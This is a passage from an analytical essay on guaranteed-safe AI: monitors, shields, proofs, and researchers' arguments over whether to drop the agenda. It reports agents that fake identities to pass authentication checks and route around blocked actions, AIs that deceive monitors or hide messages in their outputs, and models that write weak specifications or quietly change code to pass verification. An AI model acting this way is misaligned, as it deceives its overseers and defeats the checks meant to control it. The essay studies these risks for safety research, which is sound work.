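Enforcement can even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where an agent would have unknowingly made a forbidden change to a record that left it unable to complete the task. Blocking the change improved both safety and success. But *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a persistent gap between how often agents succeed and how often they succeed safely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models invent user identities to get past authentication checks, and try another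 unsafe route when a rule blocks the first.

Operators who look only at results may not notice unsafe behavior. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files and office tools, the agent still completed its task in 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs.

These numbers justify using such systems now, particularly since the systems work with models nobody can verify, but they are far from the standard that guaranteed-safe AI set out to meet. *Soteria*'s zero is also relative to its rules and comes from a single benchmark, where an agent can do only what an airline's service desk does.

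### Harm that gets past the rules

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. If a gust on the platform can push the robot three cells instead of two, the robot can fall from row 2, column 2, where the shield allowed it to stand. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the system automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. They consider the need for a model their approach's main downside, but an unavoidable one, since whether an action is safe usually depends on the situation.

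Rules for language-model agents have the same weakness, and a capable agent may search for gaps in them. *ActPlane* produced no useful rules for 58 of its 361 tasks because the task descriptions named nothing specific that an operating system could monitor.

Many of an agent's actions are also irreversible. A controller can often steer back after a mistake, but nobody can unsend an email containing a trade secret. Operators can delay some of these actions, for instance by holding outgoing emails for an hour, so that a monitor or a person can still stop them. The delay takes away some of the speed that makes an agent useful.

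Harm can build up from steps that are each within the rules. If an agent may make payments of up to £1,000 without asking, a monitor that checks each payment separately would allow forty payments of £900, a total of £36,000. A monitor that keeps a running total would stop them, but the agent could split the payments between several accounts or use a resource that nobody thought to count. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

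Checking whole plans narrows this gap. Under Meijer's proposal, the agent writes its plan as a small program, and an automatic solver searches for any case in which the program would break the rules. The program runs only if the solver finds none. Because the solver checks every path through the program, it can establish that nothing typed on the keyboard can reach the web, which is hard for a monitor that observes only one run. Existing solvers can do this, so the proposal doesn't depend on better provers. But people first have to write their business rules in a formal language. The agent also has to settle its whole plan before it starts, which doesn't suit research or negotiation, where each step depends on what the last one revealed.

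The most serious problem is that a safe state may not exist. Operators can't safely switch off an aircraft's controls in mid-flight, as they could a chatbot. In row 3, column 3 of the grid, even a perfect shield can't help, because it started too late. The operators of an AI that runs a hospital's drug supply could be in a similar position if the staff who used to do the work have left and no simple program can do it. Operators would have to keep a working alternative from the beginning, even though it costs money and seems unnecessary while the AI performs well.

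### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

An early critic who declined to co-author the founding paper considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee, because if a proof rules out an accident, there is no need to monitor for it.

This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but not to the design. The proof assumes the world model is correct, and a monitor can find evidence that it isn't. Ammann keeps this kind of monitoring in ARIA's programme for the same reason. The monitor is meant to compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies that could affect safety.

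In the water tank example, the valve opens only when the water is at 95 centimetres or below, and it lets in up to 3 centimetres a minute. The proof assumes that a shut valve lets nothing through. A monitor can test this assumption by checking whether the water rises after the program has ordered the valve shut. But if the valve sticks open, the level may already be 98 centimetres when the program gives the order and can reach 101 a minute later, so the monitor detects the fault when the tank is already overflowing.

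The monitor needs a safety margin to be useful. If the program opens the valve only at 92 or below, the level is at most 95 when the order goes out and at most 98 when the monitor detects that the water is still rising. The monitor can then close a second valve in time, if that valve works at once. This margin reduces capacity by 3 centimetres.

At the earlier error rate of one in a million per minute, if the monitor and the second valve deal with 90% of the errors in time, the lower bound on the tank's chance of staying safe for a year rises from 59% to 95%.

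Self-driving cars need a more elaborate version, since a car on a motorway can't just switch itself off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the car two specifications. The full one ranks rules by priority and applies in the situations that the engineers have modelled. A smaller core specification applies everywhere else, and the backup system has to meet it under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check whether the full model still applies and hand over to the backup before the car leaves the conditions that the model covers. If the model doesn't cover heavy snow, for example, the car would no longer try to reach its destination quickly, only to stop without hitting anyone.

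But a monitor can detect only errors that have observable effects before the damage is done. If the first gust to push the robot three cells also blows it off the platform, the monitor detects the error too late. An AI that deceives its operators would try to make everything the monitor observes match the model.

### Deploying for a limited period

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for another period. The time limit makes each proof easier and gives engineers a chance to correct any mistake a monitor has found in the world model before the next approval.

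Short deployment periods reduce the total risk only if people use what they learn in each one to improve the model. Otherwise, 365 one-day deployments in a row are as risky as a single year-long deployment.

The verifier also has to finish in time. If a proof takes six hours and the system needs a new one every day, work on tomorrow's proof has to start by the eighteenth hour, and the proof can't account for anything that happens later. Shortening the period each proof covers makes the proof easier but leaves less time to find it. Dalrymple's gatekeeper shortens the period to a single action, requiring a new certificate before each one. This is feasible only because each certificate just has to show that the backup controller could still take over.

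If automated proving stalls, operators of systems too complex to verify by hand can still deploy them for fixed periods, but they have to base each renewal on test results and the monitors' records. Risk accumulates, as it does in any gradual deployment. If provers arrive late, operators can start requiring a proof for each renewal once provers can supply one. The monitors and backup controller can stay in place to handle errors in the world model.

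## Dropping the agenda

Monitors and backup controllers let operators keep part of guaranteed-safe AI without a working prover. Funders and researchers can also drop the agenda and move to other work. The main argument for this is that other work could be a better use of their time, even if proofs would be useful. Someone who spends a year on a formal model of a power grid can't spend that year testing a frontier model for deception or studying how training shapes its character.

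Dalrymple, who was first author of the founding paper and devised ARIA's gatekeeper programme, made the most striking change of direction. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said he had been the most committed formal-verification person in AI safety and explained why he now works on something else.

### Too late for its original purpose

When Dalrymple sketched his Open Agency Architecture in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years. Many people thought this was wildly optimistic, and the AI researcher Connor Leahy told him it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple thinks the research is still roughly on schedule, with useful modelling tools due at the end of 2027, but AI has advanced too fast for that schedule. He said the method "would need to have been ready now" to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

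In this account, Dalrymple is still waiting for the theory for modelling physical systems and the software to go with it. Provers are not late, and were already improving quickly when Tegmark gave his talk *Provably Safe AI*.

He also no longer considers the plan's premise feasible. Until 2025, all his work assumed that once a safe method existed, governments would make everyone with enough computing power use it or something equivalent. One reason he changed his mind is a Chinese programme to build the advanced chip-making machines that now come from the Dutch company ASML. The programme can ruin an agreement even if it eventually fails, as long as China's leaders have good reason to believe it will succeed.

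The other reason is that AI looks less dangerous than it did. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its own AI will cause a catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and a 10% chance that a rival would secretly break a slowdown agreement and win. If both outcomes are equally bad, the government should sign the agreement, but if it later lowers the first estimate to 5%, it should continue at full speed. Dalrymple's estimate of the danger has also fallen, and the better he thinks alignment is going, the less he expects anyone to adopt his original plan. He still thinks a narrower agreement is possible, in which the United States and China keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public.

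### A lower estimate of catastrophe

In 2022 Dalrymple put the probability of an AI catastrophe at over 70%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress in alignment research, from 40–50% to 5–8%. By the time of the interview his estimate was below 5%.

Dalrymple started out as an optimist. At eight, he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He changed his mind after AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing any human games, beat the version that had learned from them. This suggested that an AI could acquire dangerous strategic skill without absorbing any human values, and he started to think about containment. He also spent some time at Oxford trying to turn wisdom into something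 a training algorithm could optimise, but made little progress.

In a written dialogue from early 2026, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Dalrymple argued that today's language models are "in the right basin", meaning that their values are close enough to good ones that further self-improvement will probably bring them closer still. He agrees with more pessimistic researchers that nobody could specify such a starting point through rewards alone, but he thinks the missing information comes from the vast amount of human writing that models learn from before they are trained to pursue goals.

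Dalrymple also points to experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code may also start to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training on one vice brings out others, and training on one virtue should bring out other virtues. Rewarding a model only for passing tests pushes it the wrong way, because deception is one way to pass. He thinks this happened to OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. He expects companies to correct such mistakes because misaligned products don't sell.

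Much of his evidence comes from talking to models. He has questioned each new generation since GPT-2 to see whether it seemed wise, and none did until Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 impressed him in 2025. He found Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 worse and Claude Fable 5 better again. He says that he can't pass this evidence on, and that listeners shouldn't change their minds just because he is convinced.

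In April 2026 he announced a new approach, "Alignment with Awakening", in which companies would train models on the texts of humanity's wisdom traditions and let the models judge their own answers, instead of rewarding them for passing tests. His ideal is the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who acts for the benefit of all beings and refuses to do harm. He also thinks that corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept human correction, is outdated. His new approach is nearly the opposite of a gatekeeper, which is designed on the assumption that nobody can trust the AI's judgement.

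Vendrov finds this change of mind remarkable whether Dalrymple is right or wrong (*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, 2026). If he is wrong, language models have fooled someone who understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, and if he is right, technical alignment is basically solved and "Alignment researchers can go home." In reply, one commenter questions how anyone could have enough evidence that current models' behaviour will persist if companies change how they build AI.

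That doubt seems justified. A model that has only learned to sound wise would give much the same answers as a wise one, so thousands of hours of conversation may not be enough to tell the two apart. Testers have the same difficulty with a model that recognises their tests. The experiments on emergent misalignment are better evidence because other people can repeat them, but they show how current models generalise, and much more capable ones may generalise differently.

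Dalrymple's low figure still leaves a lot of danger. He divides the remaining 5% roughly equally among being wrong about wisdom, an economy that crowds out farmland with solar panels, an engineered pandemic, a military first strike with AI, and a war between two powerful coalitions. In the dialogue he called a risk of 5–8% unacceptable. If he could set policy worldwide, he would pause for about 12 years to bring the risk down to 2%. He therefore treats his optimism as a reason to do different safety work rather than to stop.

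### What Dalrymple still defends

Dalrymple still thinks the original method is technically feasible for narrow uses where people can reliably check the specification of what counts as a hazard. He expects engineers to be able to build a container that even a superintelligence couldn't escape for another 20 or 30 years. Getting useful work out of a contained superintelligence is harder, because a hostile one could use its answers to influence the people who receive them.

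Dalrymple's solution is to ask only for answers that are provably unique. Suppose 1,024 designs for a protective mask meet the specification. The AI can pick any of them, so its choice can carry a hidden message of 10 bits. Engineers remove this freedom by adding criteria in order of priority, such as the smoothest surface and then the most even curvature, until only one design is best. He imagines about 50 tiebreakers. The AI must prove that its design is the unique best one. It can then only hand over the design or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit.

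Proving uniqueness is much harder than an ordinary safety proof because the prover has to rule out every alternative. Engineers can prove that a bridge will stand without proving that no better bridge exists. If automated proving stalled, the part of the plan that depends on uniqueness proofs would be among the first to fail.

Dalrymple estimates that tasks with specifications of this kind generate 5 to 12% of GDP, or roughly $5 trillion to $13 trillion a year in a world economy of $105 trillion. He gave no breakdown, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. He called it a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer. That difference helps explain why companies won't adopt the method unless their competitors have to as well.

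He has found another use for proof tools. He now expects both rogue AIs and many well-behaved ones, and he wants the well-behaved ones to form a coalition. An AI agent that receives a program from an agent it doesn't know can't inspect the other agent's motives, but it can check a proof that the program does only what its specification allows. Agents could then build on each other's work, including verified operating systems for phones and computers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (2026) likewise describes a toolkit that fleets of AI agents use to produce verified software.

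Such a proof is only about the program, though. A rogue agent could try to gain the others' trust by supplying a harmless program with a valid proof, so the coalition would need other evidence about its members.

Dalrymple also expects having many AIs to help. If 20 AIs work together and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning against the group on a given day, the chance that a majority do so on the same day is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸. But if all 20 are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they might all defect together, on average once every 1,000 days. Dalrymple therefore wants between 5 and 31 centres of power, with different instructions and preferably models from different companies. He admits a gap in his account of how the coalition would get started.

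He has dropped guaranteed-safe AI as a way to prevent dangerous AI from existing, but he still wants its tools for defending against such AI.

### The case for working on threats directly

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the early critic who declined to co-author the founding paper, had become sceptical two years earlier, for different reasons. He maintains Hypothesis, a program that around a million developers use to test their Python code with randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research, but he objects to three claims about what it can do for AI.

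People could try to verify the AI model itself, but even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round the results of arithmetic. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A proof that treats the parameters as exact real numbers may therefore not apply to the program that runs.

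In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro replied that a proof can track a range that is certain to contain each value. These ranges can grow very quickly. If x is between 0 and 1, the simplest rule for subtraction puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track how the values are related, but another commenter expected the ranges for a model with 405 billion parameters to be too wide to mean anything.

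Omohundro and Ammann both accept that proofs about the weights of large models are impractical, so they rely on gatekeepers. The editor of the field's newsletter agrees in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), calling proofs about the learned model a "nonstarter". The post treats even the compact proofs about small transformers as close to a negative result, because the work required grows almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would take nearly a thousand times as much.

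Hatfield-Dodds also disputes the claim that a world model solves the problem. He argues that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches a world that people don't fully understand. He writes, "I would rather you spend your time doing threat modelling directly", by which he means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Suppose a company wants to keep thieves from copying its AI model's weights. A formal-methods team might spend a year specifying the permitted network connections and proving that the software allows no others. A threat-modelling team would first list the ways thieves could get the weights, and might discover within a week that an unlocked cupboard of backup disks is a bigger danger than the network. The company could then lock the cupboard the same day. A proof is still worth having if the network turns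 out to be the main danger, but the company needs to do the threat modelling first to find that out.

The third claim is that AI should write verified software and tools for people, so that nobody needs to deploy general AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the software but doubts it can replace machine learning at what machine learning does best. Companies will keep using machine learning for those tasks, and someone will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks a world of AI tools would be unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and sending each answer to the robot.

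Omohundro holds that an AI that can't prove its plan is safe shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. One commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Easier proofs reduce that disadvantage where a specification exists. Negotiation and open-ended research have no specification to prove a plan against, so a company that obeyed the rule would lose that business to one that didn't.

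### A bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds was also willing to bet on his view. Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested, among other projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it by mechanical means. He thought this was an excellent test of the whole approach. A lock is small and familiar, but the proof would need a sound model of a physical object and a definition of what an attacker can do.

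In 2024 he offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would attempt such a lock or that it would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that he doesn't bet and had only argued that these projects should happen. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
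- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. If an expert succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or if no expert makes a credible attempt, each of them gives half his stake to charity.
- The design has to allow at least 1,000 different secure keys, and the attackers can study it in advance.

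At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if he has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He hasn't conceded because he is unsure how much AI could speed up the work. The deadline for the three locks is the end of December 2026.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be better evidence about interest and funding than about what provers can do. That is still useful for anyone deciding where to put their effort, since a research agenda needs people who want to carry it out. The discussion of the terms also showed that much of the work would lie in defining what counts as picking, which has to happen before the proof can begin. Commenters immediately asked whether using a custom-built device or a key-shaped gadget with pressure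 sensors and adjustable cuts would count.

### The case for continuing

Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, argues that guaranteed-safe AI deserves serious investment before anybody knows whether it will succeed, and that none of the criticisms she has met undermines that. She has in mind AI systems that could copy themselves across the internet or help people do enormous damage, but couldn't discover new physics. When she wrote her reply, she thought the leading companies' plans amounted to having a better idea by the time such systems arrived, sometimes with a promise to pause if the companies didn't have one.

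Her argument and the argument from opportunity cost can both be sound, because the right choice depends on how likely the formal work is to succeed. Suppose a grant for formal methods has a 5% chance of removing a fifth of some risk, so that it removes 1% on average. If the same money spent on threat modelling reliably removes 0.5%, the formal work is the better investment. If the formal work's chance of success is only 2%, it removes 0.4% on average, and threat modelling is better. Nobody can estimate such chances to within the three percentage points that separate these cases. Dalrymple's argument about timing is a reason to lower the estimate, which makes the formal work less attractive even if all the mathematics is sound.

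AI provers also change the comparison. When experts had to write proofs by hand, every proof took years away from other work. If AI writes the proofs, people can focus on deciding what has to be true and which attacks matter. That work is much closer to the threat modelling Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

Omohundro makes a stronger claim than Ammann. In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he argued that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods, because such AI will probably find every weakness in an unproved system. But even if proof is necessary, it may be insufficient or arrive too late. Researchers who expect it to arrive too late could agree with Omohundro about unproved systems and still prefer to work on making AI less likely to attack those systems.

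That alternative is only as good as the alignment methods it relies on. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, told Transformer that he quit his job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, since companies can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agreed that nobody has seen how well the methods work on systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will break down once models far exceed human ability.

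They said this in early 2026. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the untested situation is probably closer now. Their warnings are a good reason not to abandon safety work, but not a reason to choose guaranteed-safe AI over other kinds. Greenblatt and Leike work on other approaches.

The newsletter's editor took a middle course by rebranding the newsletter around using formal methods to secure AI. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes proof as one of several layers of defence, each with its own holes. It quotes an AI control researcher whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and who wanted someone to make sure SSH isn't broken. People who leave guaranteed-safe AI for other safety work may therefore still need some of its products.

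### Provers, timing and politics

The reasons for leaving differ in how much a better prover would help.

| Reason | What it mainly concerns | What a perfect prover would change today |
|---|---|---|
| The full method won't be ready before dangerous AI | Timing | It would save some time, but people would still have to finish the modelling tools and specifications |
| Rival powers won't agree to slow down | Politics | Very little |
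| Nobody can verify a large model's weights | Partly provers | It would find any short proof that exists, but there may be none |
| The world model may be wrong | Knowledge of the world | Nothing |
| Verified software can't replace machine learning | Competition between companies | It would make proofs cheap for tasks that have a specification |
| Models seem better aligned than people feared | The size of the danger | Nothing |

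Nobody who left or criticised the agenda gave a stall in automated proving as their reason. Hatfield-Dodds's argument about weights comes closest, but the agenda's defenders had already stopped relying on proofs about weights. Dalrymple left mainly because of timing, politics and his new confidence in the models. A funder who doesn't share that confidence has less reason to follow him, though the timing problem remains.

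Dalrymple also says the original plan could revive if an AI caused a serious disaster that was clearly different from human misuse, because governments might then shut down or slow the race. He thinks this is unlikely. But if it happened, governments would want a safe way to use powerful AI at short notice, and a method that a small team had kept working on would be available much sooner than one that researchers had abandoned in 2026.

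## Whether proof was the main obstacle

Most of the reasons people give for giving up on guaranteed-safe AI would still apply if provers were perfect. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that proving was never the main obstacle. In his view, the hard parts are describing the physical world precisely enough and defining harm, and a prover does neither. Ammann, replying to him and other critics, agreed that every guarantee is about a model of the world rather than the world itself, but disagreed about how good the model has to be.

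The dispute affects which fallback to choose, because some fallbacks need a world model and a specification as much as a full proof does.

### Dickson's argument

Dickson points out that proofs are about symbols. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software wouldn't make it fail. Their guarantee didn't cover the physical process of landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Removing that risk would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

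To extend the proof from the software to the landing, engineers would need formal rules for everything else involved. Dickson thinks such rules are out of reach for the most worrying AI threats. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because modellers can't know who will read a chatbot's answer or where it will end up.

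Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience. But another commenter doubted that anyone could use that theory to work out how water freezes under pressure without having seen experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues also trust the basic laws, but they expect that building models of real systems and verifying them against those laws will take an immense amount of computation.

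Prediction also requires measurements of the starting conditions, even when the laws are correct. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. They want to infer such facts from observations and treat what remains unknown as uncertainty in the model.

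Dickson also notes that a proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, would be worth a lot of money even without any threat from AI. Nobody has such a proof for any physical machine, so he concludes that these proofs aren't close to practical.

In 2024, high cost was another good explanation for the absence of proofs about physical machines. Few companies paid for proofs even for software, and Omohundro expected AI to change that. AI has since made proofs far cheaper, so cost explains less than it did. The largest proofs of 2026 are about mathematics and software. If proofs about physical machines are still missing in a few years, Dickson's argument will be much stronger than when he made it.

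Automated proving came to mathematics first because mathematical proofs need no model of the world. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models is having no model at all, because the specification holds in every possible world, as with the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that a library never crashes, however, needs a description of the processor, and a proof about a grid controller needs a description of the grid. We can therefore learn little from the provers' record in mathematics about how hard it is to build world models.

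### A model can be true without being exact

Ammann's main reply is that a world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows everything the real system can do. It doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 49.

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness formally for systems that involve chance. Without chance, the definition reduces to one condition. Suppose each real state x corresponds to at least one simplified state a in the model. The model is sound if, whenever x corresponds to a and the real system moves from x to x′, the model allows a move from a to some a′ that corresponds to x′. By applying this condition step by step, we can match every real sequence of states to one in the model. So if no sequence the model allows ends in a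 collision, the real system can't have a collision either.

A hospital robot might carry linen along corridors at up to 1 metre per second and be able to stop within half a second. Nobody can predict where a nurse will walk, so the model assumes people can move in any direction at up to 8 metres per second. If nobody in the building ever moves faster than that, a person can cover at most 4 metres while the robot brakes, and the robot at most half a metre. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 4.5 metres, it will therefore stop before the two can touch.

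This bound is sound, and it is useful in a quiet corridor. The proof doesn't require an exact model, and this one is very inexact, since hardly anybody in a hospital runs at 8 metres per second.

Now suppose the robot must commit to ten seconds of movement at a time and cannot stop partway. A person can cover 80 metres in that time and the robot 10, so the robot may set off only when nobody is within 90 metres. That bound is just as sound, but in a busy hospital the robot would never move.

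The engineers could tighten the limit by assuming that people move at no more than 2 metres per second. The robot that can brake would then need to brake only when someone is within 1.5 metres, so it could work on crowded wards. But a nurse running to an emergency would move faster than that, making the assumption false. Even with a perfect prover that could prove all three versions, people would still have to find a limit that is both true and tight enough to be useful.

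The hospital robot also illustrates how Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people. They would list everything a person might do and have the verifier check the specification for each possibility. This works for collisions, because people can only move so fast, which limits the harm, but it doesn't work for a chatbot, because the verifier would reject almost every answer on the grounds that a reader might do something terrible with it.

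Ammann accepts this limit. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals decide. She recommends it where the science is solid and small disturbances don't grow out of control, such as in power grids and supply chains. She and Dickson therefore largely agree about misinformation and disagree mainly about physical systems.

She cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation, as evidence that a simple model can be enough. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, and adding three imaginary springs made the simulation good enough for the robot to beat most humans. The robot shows that a simple model can be useful, but it doesn't show that the model is sound, because nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber.

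Dickson suspects that even a weak guarantee about an AI threat, such as one with 50% confidence, would require nearly as detailed a model as a strong guarantee would. The hospital robot is a counterexample for collisions. For viruses, Ammann's cautious test of whether a viral protein can get into a human cell would greatly simplify the model by replacing the whole body with a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. But DNA can also do harm without a virus. Someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, and a model that leaves out this route isn't sound.

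### When the designer looks for the gaps

Omohundro's favourite example of reliable modelling is bridges. There are about five million of them, and they rarely fall down, because engineers follow well-tested rules about materials and loads. He wants to write these rules in Lean, so that an AI can design a bridge and prove that the design follows them.

One commenter objected that bridge-design rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit the places where the rules don't quite capture what makes a bridge safe. This is a serious problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because the designer may be an AI that nobody trusts. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably can't withstand such an adversary. He would have engineers define a class of attackers and prove that none of them can succeed.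 That proof would require another model, covering everything those attackers can do.

A gap in the model can make a plan unsafe even if the designer isn't hostile. If the hospital robot's model omits people hidden behind a blind corner, a planner that looks for the fastest safe route will tend to choose blind corners, because in the model they are always empty. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where it is known as Goodhart's law. A measurable proxy for harm may match our judgement in ordinary situations but not once a powerful system optimises for it.

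### How model error limits a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for model error shows that a better prover can add little when the model is poor. As in the water tank example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety.

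Compare this with a weaker prover that can't rule out danger within the model and leaves a 1% risk over the whole run. Subtracting that risk gives the guaranteed chance of safety over 1,000 steps:

| Model error per step | With the weaker prover | With a perfect prover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 89% | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 98% | 99% |

In the first row, the perfect prover adds one percentage point, while a model with a tenth of the error adds 53 points. At an error of 0.001, the system could run for only ten steps before the guarantee fell to 99%.

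These figures are minimums. Many model errors are harmless, and a real system may do much better than 37%. But the formula needs a trustworthy value for ε, and engineers usually have to estimate it from past operation. If a planner steers the system towards blind corners, the model can be wrong far more often than it was in that data.

Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the claim that good enough models are impossible. They argue that an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it can do only if the world is predictable enough to model. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but the defenders' job is still harder than the attacker's, because their model has to cover every plan the attacker might try, while the attacker needs to predict the results of only one.

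They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that those assumptions are at least written down in a world model. Other people can then challenge them. In the hospital, a porter who read the list of assumptions would probably notice the blind corner.

### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence on what goes wrong around a proof comes from ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. Fonseca's team read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

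| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once if the network duplicates a packet |
| The verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, the tools could approve an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | Verdi assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, so a partial one crashed the server |
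| The verified protocols | 0 | |

More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols, while mature programs without proofs had many, so the proofs worked as intended. The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions in the proofs about how the network and disks behaved, which are small errors in a world model. In Chapar, for example, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets, so a user could see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

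The study supports Dickson only in part. A better prover could extend the proofs to much of the connecting code, as recent proofs about compiled programs have begun to do, but it wouldn't have fixed the two errors in the specifications. Checking assumptions can take little effort. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing kit that Fonseca and colleagues built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But the study covered three research prototypes, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

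### When AI writes the specification

People wrote those specifications by hand. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the effort this takes as a fundamental limit on the use of formal verification. That limit is a reason to have AI write specifications too.

An AI that writes a formal specification may fit it to the program instead of to what people want. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models the task description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification. Some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak to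 expose the bug or described the bug as intended behaviour. At best, more elaborate prompting reduced the problem without eliminating it. An AI method that reasoned about the programs in ordinary language was better at telling which ones met their requirements.

A model can also silently change the code to fit its specification, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that existing methods don't check for this.

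*Verified but Vacuous* reproduced an earlier method for writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no formal guarantee about their result, so the verifier's approval meant little. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separate specification. The prompt came from the earlier method and its example contained no such guarantee, so the problem is more with how people count successes than with the model.

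More worryingly, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests under a stricter method that required every program to be tied to a specification. The paper gives the example of a program that is supposed to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

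Smaller models often write weak conditions of this kind. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B added conditions to programs that were correct. It scored 0.63 out of 1 on whether its conditions held when the program ran correctly, but only 0.26 on whether they caught deliberately introduced bugs. Stronger models do better, though they may not improve as fast as provers did. Provers can learn from a proof checker, but no checker exists for whether a specification matches what a person meant.

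### Finding out what people meant

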